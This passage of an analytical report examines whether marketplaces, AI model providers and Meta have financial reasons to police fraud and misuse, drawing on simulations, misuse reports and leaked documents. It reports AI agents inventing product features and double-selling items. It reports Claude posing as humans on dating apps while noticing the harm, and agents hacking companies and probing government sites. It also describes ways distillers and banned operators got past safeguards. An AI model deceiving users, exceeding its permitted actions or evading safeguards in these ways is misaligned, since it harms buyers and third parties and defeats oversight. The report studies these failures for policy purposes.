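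The model describes sellers with a reputation worth keeping, which most ClawHub attackers did not have. A lower rating does not deter someone who never planned to use the account again. These attackers uploaded many skills at once from accounts that looked like any new publisher's. *Technical Report* found that bad actors republished the same malicious skill under new names and new authors.

### Penalties based on complaints

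Even a seller that wants to stay on a platform may lie if the platform cannot check its claims. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a shop where AI agents write product listings and compete for buyers. Although instructed to be honest, the agents invented product features under competitive pressure at rates of 63% to 80%, depending on the model. The platform was never told which claims were false and received only complaints, including mistaken ones from satisfied buyers.

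Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for this situation. The platform ignores complaints up to the level that an honest seller would expect from mistakes. Above that level, it lowers the seller's rating, and it does so more severely for highly rated sellers, because buyers trust them more and so catch fewer of their lies. If *r* is the rating on a scale from 0 to 1, *D* is the complaint rate and *t* is the level of complaints the platform ignores, the penalty is:

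*c*(1 + *λr*)(*D* − *t*), or zero if *D* is below *t*

The platform chooses *c*, the overall severity of the penalty, and *λ* sets how much faster the penalty grows for trusted sellers. In the simulation, *λ* was about 3.6 and *t*, the complaint rate allowed for mistakes, was about 7.5%. With *c* set to 1, a five-star seller loses 1.15 stars in one round when 12.5% of buyers complain, while a seller loses nothing when 7% complain. Without this allowance, a penalty harsh enough to deter liars would also gradually lower honest sellers' ratings.

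The penalty protected buyers by moving sales away from liars, and it did not harm honest sellers. It made the agents more honest only when combined with a note that appears in an agent's instructions after its rating falls and prompts it to reconsider its behavior. Stating the penalty rule in advance did not have the same effect. The need for the note is a serious limitation in an open market, because an operator who profits from lying has no reason to install it.

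Yang and colleagues assume that the platform wants to maximise buyers' welfare. A marketplace that earns fees loses little revenue by doing so if buyers switch to another seller on the same site, but more if they go elsewhere or buy nothing. A complaint-based penalty does not protect third parties who cannot complain.

### When agents trade for their users

AI agents may also cheat when nobody has told them to. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand market where agents buy and sell goods for their users. They first ran three markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days, using items and prices from eBay. They then made copies of each market. In each copy, one of five AI models controlled 20 of the agents for another seven days, with ordinary instructions, deadlines or orders to exploit other traders. There were 45 runs in all.

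With ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Deadlines led every model to do this more often, and the number of agreed deals rose from 1,457 to 1,921. A platform charging a flat fee per agreed deal would have earned about 32% more, including fees on promises that sellers could not keep.

When the tested sellers were ordered to exploit others, the share of their agreed deals that went through despite a missing item or an overstated condition rose from 15.4% to 33.4%. It reached 55.5% for GPT-5.4. Average weekly earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33, mostly from sales of items the sellers never had. The 15.4% rate under ordinary instructions fits the earlier point that an operator may not know its agent is harmful.

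Some of these failures would be easy to prevent. The simulated platform let a seller accept several offers for one item, but a real marketplace could reserve the item as soon as the seller accepted the first. Inspections in the simulation returned the quality recorded with the listing, so they may not have exposed exaggerations that a person would notice immediately. Wang and colleagues ran each combination of market, model and instructions only once, so small differences between models mean little, but the pattern across all five models is stronger evidence.

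### Whether strict rules do more harm than good

A platform could respond to such results by taxing, auditing and freezing agents much more aggressively. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) tests such rules in a simulated economy and reports that strict governance reduced total welfare by 40%, from 181 to 108.5, without reducing the average expected harmfulness of the deals agents accepted.

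That comparison is weak because the two economies differed in more than their rules. The ungoverned economy had five agents, two of them opportunistic or deceptive. The strictly governed one had seven, four of them opportunistic, deceptive or openly hostile, and its harmful deals did more damage. Equal harm in a more dangerous population could even mean that the rules worked.

The tests in which Aiersilan and Savitt changed one rule at a time are more informative. Raising a transaction tax from zero to 30% cut welfare from 136 to 72 and slightly increased harmfulness. Audits made almost no difference to either. A fairly strict threshold for freezing agents whose deals looked harmful reduced harmfulness by about 8% compared with a lenient one, but it also reduced welfare by 26%. The strictest threshold was worse on both measures.

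Most of the agents in these tests followed fixed scripts and could not become more honest to avoid a tax or an audit. Penalties could not deter them, so they were almost certain to look wasteful. In a companion experiment, charging agents for harm and letting them adapt which deals they accepted reduced measured harm by 34% and increased welfare.

The welfare measure also leaves out harm that the agents do not pay for. In one test, Aiersilan and Savitt charged each side of a deal for a growing share of the harm the deal caused, and measured welfare fell from 262 to −67. The harm itself stayed the same, but at the highest setting each side paid for all of it, so the measure counted it twice. Counting all the harm once gives a welfare of about 97 at every setting. The simulation therefore offers little evidence that protecting outsiders makes society poorer.

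All of these simulations are more useful for finding ways a rule can fail than for predicting how well it would work on a real platform. Their designers chose how often buyers complain, how many agents cheat and how much harm each act of cheating does. Yang and colleagues, for example, assumed how fast complaints fall as a seller's rating rises, because a platform cannot observe it. A marketplace would have to measure such numbers before setting a penalty.

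### Tying agents to people

Several proposals would make it harder for a banned operator to return, but to very different degrees. ERC-8004 would give an agent a public record that can follow it across markets. But anyone can cheaply create a new identity and abandon a bad record, so the system mainly helps honest agents prove their history. ClawHub already lets publishers of some software packages link their releases to a GitHub repository, and it may later add cryptographic signatures to skills. Both measures help show where a release came from, but they don't necessarily reveal who is behind it.

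Verifying identity goes further, because a platform can ask for a business registration, a payment account in a real name or an identity document, and refuse anyone it has already banned. Suppose finding and removing a malicious operator takes one $20 review. If the operator returns every week, keeping it out for a year costs $1,040. If the operator needs a year to obtain a new verified identity, the cost is $20. A known operator is also less likely to escape paying a court judgment. A determined criminal could still buy or steal someone else's verified account.

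A refundable deposit would be less intrusive, but its effect would depend heavily on whether the platform charged it per account or per listing. At $5 per account, the twelve accounts that one security team linked to the ClawHub campaign would have needed only $60 in deposits. At $5 per skill, the publisher of 354 malicious skills would have had to deposit $1,770 and would have lost it when the skills were removed, while an honest developer with three skills would have deposited $15 and eventually got it back. According to Koi, the malware used in the campaign rents for $500 to $1,000 a month, so $1,770 would have been a significant extra expense but perhaps not a prohibitive one.

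The platform also loses some honest sellers because of these checks. If 1,000 sellers pay $10 each, losing 5% of them costs $500 in fees. Verified identity makes enforcement cheaper, but a platform still has no financial reason to enforce its rules if it has no liability and its customers will not leave.

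## Companies that sell access to AI models

A company that sells access to an AI model can see much more of what an agent does than a marketplace can, because every request passes through its servers. But it also loses income when it cuts an agent off. If an agent uses $2,000 worth of tokens a month and the provider spends $1,200 on computing to serve it, banning the agent costs the provider $800 a month. As in Hua and Spier's model, the provider gains nothing from the ban if the victims are strangers who cannot sue.

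A provider has a financial reason to act against fraud on itself and its customers, even if it has none to protect anyone else. If an agent's operator pays with a stolen credit card, the bank will probably reverse the charge, so a ban saves the provider $1,200 a month. If the operator uses a stolen API key, the code that gives a customer's software access to the model, the provider bills the customer whose key was stolen. That customer may refuse to pay or may move to another provider.

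### What providers disclose

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on misuse of their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including espionage, extortion, fraud and propaganda. OpenAI (2025) disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month. Google (2026) reported disabling accounts linked to malicious activity, but did not say how many.

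Anthropic also publishes the total number of accounts it bans. It banned 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier figures below come from the February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 editions.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
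| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic's error rate is hard to work out from these numbers because there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans in the first half of 2026. If the overturned bans were the only mistakes, 0.4% of the bans were wrong. If the bans that weren't appealed were wrong as often as those that were, Anthropic made about 1.2 million mistakes.

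Anthropic does not break the bans down by reason either. Both 2026 editions list violations of its usage policy, its commercial and consumer terms, and its rules on which countries it serves. The increase is therefore not evidence that Anthropic became eight times better at protecting outsiders, since it could come partly from resellers opening accounts in bulk for customers in countries Anthropic does not serve.

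None of the three companies seems to have published how much revenue its bans cost or how much misuse it missed. Anthropic chose its case studies because they were notable or novel, and says they are not typical. It reports how long the abuse lasted in only some cases. For example, one hacker used stolen API keys to attack European political organisations for a month, and a researcher discussed bird flu experiments with Anthropic's models for several weeks. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of banned accounts without giving their size or how long they had been active.

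### Two cases, from first use to ban

A studio in China built more than 20 dating apps in which Claude, Anthropic's family of models, posed as real people. Users, mainly in the United States, bought in-app coins to keep sending messages. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages. The studio also used paid workers who could make video calls, so that suspicious users would see a human face.

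The studio instructed Claude never to admit that it was automated. The instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation showed how the studio made money. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some where users disclosed a serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

Anthropic eventually banned the accounts of the studio and its employees, and alerted Apple, Google and other AI companies. The company does not say when the studio first used Claude, how it discovered the apps or when it banned the accounts. The fraud may have lasted much longer than the two weeks Anthropic measured.

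The ban probably cost Anthropic little. If each message used 2,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens, at $1 and $5 per million, the studio would have paid about $5,300 over the two weeks, or $138,000 a year at that rate. A large company can easily give that up, so the ban is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if a major customer were harming people.

The other case involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding payment not to publish it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and access keys. The affiliates used credentials like these to break into companies, where they sometimes found API keys for Claude and began using them for their own work. They used one key for roughly three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity platform and continue an attack on a nonprofit.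 In a separate attack, AI agents did nearly all the work of copying login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

Anthropic banned accounts linked to the affiliates and contacted victims and authorities. Again, it does not say when the group first used Claude, or whether its own monitoring or a complaint from the key's owner ended the activity after three weeks. Unless Anthropic refunded the owner, it kept the payment for the tokens used in the attacks. The owner could complain about the bill and change providers, but the retail chain could not unless it was also a customer.

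### When the provider is the victim

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. A provider objects when a rival does it secretly, because the rival may soon sell a similar product for less. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. If each had earned Anthropic three cents, the total would be about $4.5 million. Anthropic would still lose overall if a competing model later took $10 million of its business.

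On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies described fake accounts, intermediaries that removed identifying data, and unauthorised resellers known as "transfer stations". When a provider blocked one route, the operators switched automatically to another. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

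The agencies recommended that providers detect distillation, change their responses to it and share intelligence with one another (Caixin Global, 2026). One recommended response was to subtly alter answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objected that an honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way to know. Anthropic had already faced a similar complaint. In June 2026, after a backlash, it promised to tell users when it rejected or downgraded a request on national security grounds (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

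Anthropic has developed its defences in response to specific tricks. Distillers particularly want a model's reasoning, the working it produces before an answer, because it is useful training material. Claude therefore returned a coded reference instead of its raw reasoning, but Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful. Since Fable 5.1, new API accounts also cannot edit earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal its reasoning.

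Anthropic also tries to trace suspicious accounts to a single organisation, so it can ban them together. It runs classifiers (automated filters) trained to recognise distillation, and it can require users to prove their identity. But these measures did not stop Alibaba quickly. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. At its peak, the campaign produced almost 3 million exchanges a day.

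Suing is difficult even for a victim as rich as a leading AI company. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance told Caixin Global that US companies had chosen to lobby because they had no clear claim under US or Chinese law. Someone who loses money to a fake dating profile is much less able to sue or lobby.

### Whether providers try harder for themselves

If providers police mainly to protect their income, they should put more effort into stopping distillation than into stopping crimes against strangers, and some evidence fits this. Anthropic changed how Claude presents its reasoning, which affects every customer who wants to read it, and counted the exchanges it attributed to most of the companies involved. The subtitle of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) lists distillation first. OpenAI's June report concentrated on propaganda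 about AI and technology policy, including false claims about OpenAI itself, although most of the posts attracted little or no attention.

The topics a company covers in its public reports are a poor measure of its effort to police misuse. The May edition of Google's report led with attacks on vulnerable software, and in July OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described a Cambodian group that ran investment and romance scams. Anthropic's strictest filters, which cover biology and hacking, mostly protect people who aren't its customers and sometimes block paying customers.

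The same measure can also serve both purposes. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because of the cybersecurity safeguards. It turned to an older Claude model and to a rival US company's model, whose safeguards its employees considered weaker. In the dating case, most of the studio's accounts belonged to Chinese proxy networks of the kind distillers also use. Anthropic often catches these networks through its general checks for account abuse. A provider that pursues distillers will therefore also catch some fraudsters, though it may miss those who open ordinary accounts at home.

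A higher success rate against distillers would not prove greater effort either, because thousands of accounts sending similar requests are probably easier to spot than one person asking for help with a phishing email. The ban totals are not useful evidence of effort. The account pools that Anthropic describes for Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and Xiaomi total roughly 12,000 accounts. Even if Anthropic had banned all of them in the first half of 2026, they would be only about 0.1% of its bans in that period.

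Public data cannot show whether providers work harder to protect themselves than to protect third parties. Answering this would require figures on spending, staff hours and time to detection for each kind of abuse, along with the results of tests in which outsiders tried to misuse the model. Providers do not seem to publish this information.

### Grok and the regulators

In late December 2025, users of Elon Musk's social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. Some of the resulting sexualised images showed children. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X about the images on 5 January 2026.

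On 9 January X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make such images there, but those who brought in revenue still could. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia followed on 11 January. On 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation, which could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. On 14 January, the day California's attorney general announced an investigation, X said it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. This restriction also covered subscribers. The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January.

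The women in the photographs could not protect themselves by leaving X, because anyone else could still upload their pictures. X first restricted only non-paying users, which preserved its revenue. It did not extend the restriction to paying users until two governments had blocked Grok and a regulator had begun a case that could end in a large fine. Public criticism was also growing during those two weeks, so the dates alone cannot show how much of the change was due to regulators.

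### What safeguards cost providers

Providers can fairly reply that they already turn away legitimate business to prevent harm. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic suspend Fable over cybersecurity concerns. Two weeks later, Anthropic reached an agreement to release it again and said a new safeguard would reject some harmless requests, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor complained that the White House's restrictions made the models harder to use for defence. This is good evidence that safeguards hinder legitimate use, but weak evidence that a provider would adopt them without government pressure.

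Restricting the strongest models seems to limit misuse. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse that Anthropic described in September involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. Some abuse had moved to Anthropic's weaker models. The bird flu researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which had weaker safeguards, and Anthropic judged that the models gave mostly clerical help.

Filters also cannot detect a scientist's intent. Two researchers used Claude to study toxins that could lead to painkillers or to weapons. The biology filter let most of their work through because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons. The company concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to vetted users, which leaves fewer potential customers.

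Business customers give providers another reason to invest in safety. A company that builds a product on Claude wants Anthropic to notice if someone steals its API key, because it may otherwise have to pay for the tokens the thief uses. An investigations team hired to reassure such companies can also find hackers who attack people who aren't customers.

But some businesses pay for services that keep no record of their requests. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered that a platform had used such a service to hide the work of its users, who were virologists in countries where Anthropic does not sell Claude. Demand from businesses can make a provider more willing to investigate, but it can also leave the provider without the records it needs to do so.

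### What critics say

Marcus (2026) argues in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* that AI companies continued with risky agents because agents use far more tokens than chatbots and so bring in more revenue. The incentive is real, but Marcus does not show that any provider kept a harmful customer for the fees.

The incidents that prompted the article also provide little evidence about whether a provider will ban a paying customer. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had behaved problematically, in internal tests and in the real world. The named cases involved OpenAI's own agents, including the ones that hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, likewise describes agents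 that OpenAI itself was running. These cases raise serious doubts about whether the companies can control their own agents, which is a different problem.

A better-supported criticism is that outsiders have few ways to check the providers' enforcement. The companies choose which cases to publish, and there seems to be no independent audit of their bans. The EU's Digital Services Act requires Anthropic to report on content moderation, but only for certain features of its Claude.ai website and apps.

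Providers have also needed outsiders to alert them to some abuse. OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian scammers after a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from a project that investigates the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company. Both providers acted on the information, but their own monitoring had not caught these users first.

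### How banned customers return

Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' platform in May 2026 and helped take down the networks that disguised its location. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the scientists continued to reach Claude through other companies. The operator also changed the software so that biology questions Claude would probably refuse went to a competitor's more permissive model.

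Resellers make it easy for banned users to return. They open accounts in bulk or buy stolen API keys, then sell access to people whom the provider has banned or does not serve. According to ASIS International, an investigation by a committee of the US House of Representatives found that Chinese users kept their access through resellers, proxies and foreign intermediaries even after American companies tightened their controls. One account that Anthropic examined belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them was drafting a grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus. If Anthropic bans such an account, it cuts off every customer, including any who have done nothing dangerous.

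Some resellers cheat their own customers. One group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly supplied a different model, and installed software that stole the buyers' Anthropic credentials. It then sold those credentials to other resellers. The theft therefore harmed people with genuine Anthropic accounts, which gives Anthropic a direct reason to pursue the group.

No provider can cut off a user who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The developer publishes the trained model for anyone to download, so the user doesn't need an account. The news site Security Affairs reported that Xanthorox, a supposedly custom AI for writing malware, was a combination of commercial and open-source tools.

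Bans still have some effect, because the alternatives are not as good. Criminals steal API keys, which they would have little reason to do if free models served them just as well. OpenAI noted that Chinese influence operators had used ChatGPT even though open-weight Chinese models were available, but it could not determine why.

A ban's effect depends on how long it keeps the customer from using a comparable model. If the dating studio could switch to an equally good model on the same day, the ban would cost Anthropic about $138,000 a year and protect nobody. If switching took a month, the ban would prevent about five million deceptive messages. Providers can lengthen the delay by warning one another, as Anthropic did in this case, but a warning cannot stop someone from running an open-weight model at home.

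## Scam advertising on Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is one of the few platforms whose internal calculations about enforcement have become public. Almost all of its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion came from advertisers. Users defrauded by scam ads can leave, but someone whose friends are all on Facebook gives up a lot by leaving.

In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on a cache of Meta's internal documents. More articles followed in December, some written with Engen Tham. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces the series. The documents date from 2021 to 2025 and come from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions, according to Gulf Times' reprint of the first article, *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune*.

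### What the scams were worth

In late 2024 Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of its revenue that year, or about $16 billion. For the narrower category of "higher risk" scam ads, which showed clear signs of fraud, staff estimated that users saw about 15 billion a day and that Meta earned about $7 billion a year. That is roughly $1,280 per million views. If just one view in a million led somebody to lose more than that, victims lost more than Meta earned.

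Meta disputes the 10.1% figure. Its spokesman Andy Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give Reuters a corrected number. Rima Amin, a Meta security policy manager, later told a London conference that "real scams" might have made up 3–4% of revenue in 2024, according to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads ‘might’ have accounted for* (2026). That would be $4.9–6.6 billion, not far below the $7 billion in the documents, so Meta had a great deal of revenue to lose by either estimate.

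### Who got banned

Meta's automated systems estimate the probability that each advertiser is committing fraud. Meta banned an advertiser only when this estimate was at least 95%. If the only options were to ban an advertiser or do nothing, this threshold would make sense for a company that considered one wrongful ban as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters in place. If the estimates are accurate, about nine of every ten advertisers rated at 90% are fraudulent, but under this rule Meta would ban none of them.

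Some caution about banning advertisers is reasonable, because a mistaken ban can cut a small business off from its customers, but Meta was most lenient with its biggest advertisers. It blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Large advertisers run more ads and will collect more mistaken flags, but Meta could have allowed for that by looking at the share of an advertiser's ads that broke the rules.

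Meta also paid more attention to scams that affected people it wanted to keep on its platforms. In 2022 it told staff to focus on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because these scams risked upsetting public figures and advertisers. According to estimates in a 2023 document, users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports.

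### Charging suspects more

Advertisers on Meta compete in an automated auction for each chance to show an ad. In 2024 Meta introduced "penalty bids", which make suspected fraudsters below the 95% threshold pay more to win.

Suppose a suspected scammer buys 1,000 ad slots at $10 each, and the penalty raises its price to $15. If the scammer cuts back to 800 slots, users see 20% fewer of its ads, and Meta's income from it rises from $10,000 to $12,000. If the scammer cuts back to 500, that income falls to $7,500, but Meta can sell the other 500 slots to the next-highest bidders. At $9 each, those slots bring in $4,500, so Meta again receives $12,000 in total.

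The penalty therefore drives away scams that were barely profitable, and Meta collects more from the rest. The scammers who keep paying are probably those who take the most from each victim. Meta would also lose more by banning them later, because each now pays more. If Meta suspects the right advertisers, the scheme at least avoids the problem in Hua and Spier's model, where raising the fee for everyone drives out safe sellers first.

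Stone said the penalties were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and a slight fall in ad revenue. If so, the penalties deterred scammers and were not a net source of profit. But Meta sometimes used them where a ban seems the obvious response. After finding that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules on deceptive practices, Meta raised the prices it charged the company. Meta says it later cut ties. Reuters found that the address listed for Beijing Tengze's headquarters did not exist.

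### A ceiling on lost revenue

According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million, in the first half of that year. Meta was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that carried "higher legal risk", so the team could block ads worth less than 4% of that amount. Honest ads that Meta blocked by mistake also counted towards the limit.

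A ceiling like this gives the team a good reason to avoid mistakes and to start with the scams that do the most harm per dollar of revenue. But once the team reaches the ceiling, it has to leave any remaining scammers alone, however many people they are defrauding.

Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He may be right, since four scam campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had brought in a combined $67 million a month, enough to reach the limit in about two months. But the manager in charge told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

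Meta's handling of advertising from China is stronger evidence that revenue limited enforcement. Chinese companies cannot use Facebook to sell to people in China, but they spent more than $18 billion advertising to foreigners on Meta's platforms in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of this came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. It set up a special team, which cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Then, after what one document called a strategy "pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg), Meta asked the team to pause and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back up to about 16%.

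Stone said the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts everywhere, including in China. But staff were still taking revenue into account in May 2025, when they found 800 accounts that had bought $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. Asked whether Meta would punish the advertising agencies behind the biggest spenders, one employee said "the revenue impact is too high". Staff proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the ads. Stone said these figures were not final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

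### Fines that matter and fines that don't

Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam ads. A November 2024 document put Meta's revenue from the legally riskiest of these ads at $3.5 billion every six months, and concluded that this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement. The same document said Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy.

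How a fine is calculated matters as well as its size. If Meta expects to pay $1 billion whatever it does, removing one more scammer saves it nothing. Taiwan took a better approach and threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for each scam ad from an advertiser whose identity it had not verified. Meta's ad sales there were about $1.9 billion a year, so fines on roughly 10,600 such ads would have equaled a year's sales. Meta's staff concluded that leaving Taiwan would be cheaper than disobeying, and the company hurried to verify its advertisers. It paid only about $590,000 in fines there in 2025.

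Taiwan's government reports that investment scam ads fell by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94%. These declines cannot all be attributed to verification, because the government also built an AI system to scan Meta's ads and set up a website where citizens could report them. Meta's own tests in Taiwan and Singapore found that verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29%. But Meta's system showed the blocked ads more often to users in other countries, which moved much of the harm there and recovered much of the lost revenue.

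Regulators also need a way to check what a platform is doing. Japanese officials searched Meta's public Ad Library for scams, so Meta's staff worked out which words people used in their searches, ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found. Stone pointed out that this also removed the ads from Facebook and Instagram, but it made the search results a poor guide to everything else on the platform. Japan did not impose the verification rules Meta had feared. Officials could have drawn a random sample of ads, which Meta could not have cleaned up in advance.

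### Meta's defence

Meta's general objection is that the documents present "a selective view". Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* quotes a fuller version of the statement, in which the company said the documents focus on its efforts to measure the problem and leave out much of what it did about it. Stone said Meta made the 10.1% estimate to plan its spending on enforcement, and then made the investments. He also said Meta fights scams because users and legitimate advertisers do not want them. Some documents support him. They show that Meta planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027, and that managers praised staff who reduced scams.

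Stone said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months. In March, Meta (2026) said that in 2025 it had removed more than 159 million scam ads, 92% of them before anyone reported them, and 10.9 million accounts linked to criminal scam centres.

These are substantial efforts, but the figures do not show what share of scams Meta catches. The 92% covers only ads it removed. The 159 million cannot be compared with the 15 billion showings a day, because Meta may show one ad millions of times. The fall in user reports is better evidence, though people may also stop reporting scams if they find that nothing happens. Meta could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing an updated version of the estimate it disputes.

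### After the publicity

The biggest change since November 2025 is Meta's target, set in early 2026, of getting 90% of its ad revenue from verified advertisers by the end of the year. Meta had earlier estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion to set up and could eventually cost up to 4.8% of its revenue, or $7.9 billion a year at the 2024 level. It had planned to announce universal verification in 2025 but cancelled the announcement.

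It is hard to say how much of this is due to the articles, because the verified share had already risen from 55% in 2024 to 70% by the end of 2025, and regulators in several countries were demanding more. The target also leaves a lot of room for scams, since the unverified tenth of Meta's revenue would be about $20 billion at 2025 levels, more than the entire $16 billion in the disputed estimate. Meta says this remainder will come from low-risk businesses, such as a local ice cream shop, which will give scammers a good reason to pose as such businesses.

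In May 2026, Santa Clara County in California sued Meta over scam ads. The county alleges that the ads also squeeze out honest small businesses (BLB&G, 2026, *Santa Clara County Counsel Files Landmark Civil Prosecution*). This is plausible in an auction, where a scammer's bid can raise the price for everyone else. In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue over the issue, seeking penalties, restitution and the surrender of Meta's gains. Meta called the suit "unfounded" (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). The day before Rhode Island sued, a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion in a data privacy case. Although that case was not about scams, the order makes $1 billion look like a low estimate of what a court or regulator might impose.

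Most recently, on 3 December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam ads (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission wants better checks on who is behind each ad and easier ways to report scams. It could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide revenue, which would be more than $12 billion. Meta "firmly" rejected the finding, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

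Meta's staff estimated that being required to repay users' scam losses in Europe and Britain could cost the company as much as $9.3 billion. Unlike a single large fine, this cost would decrease with each scam Meta prevented. The EU has taken up the idea of required repayment in its payment rules.

### Section 230

In the United States, Section 230 makes it hard for scam victims to recover anything from Meta, because courts cannot treat a website as the publisher or speaker of information somebody else provided. This protection can cover a scammer's ad even though Meta takes money to show it. The law also protects websites that remove objectionable material in good faith, so Meta is legally free to police ads but not required to.

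In August 2026 Meta invoked Section 230 against a suit over fake investment ads that used real financial advisers' faces (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit*). In what appears to be the same case, a federal judge called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling" (Law360, *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*). People whose faces appear in such ads may not use Facebook, so leaving it would not help them.

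Section 230 does not protect a company from liability for content it helped develop, so one way around the law is to argue that Meta helped make the ads. Rhode Island alleges that Meta helped create, refine and target scam ads, according to *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, from the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office. A test by Horwitz lends this some support. He bought ads asking whether people wanted to earn 10% a week, and Meta's AI tool offered him ten new versions, one of which promised steady weekly income from a "proven system" that did not exist.

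Plaintiffs can also sue over a company's own promises. Meta argues that it never promised in its terms of service to perform the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). Google faced a similar claim over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in its Play Store, which it had allegedly advertised as safe. A federal judge ruled that Section 230 barred the claims but let the plaintiffs revise them, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*.

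The Play Store case is the closer parallel for a marketplace that lists other people's agents, and it suggests that US victims would struggle to hold the marketplace liable. A company whose model writes a phishing email is in a weaker legal position because it helped produce the email, but courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to such companies.

### What carries over to AI agents

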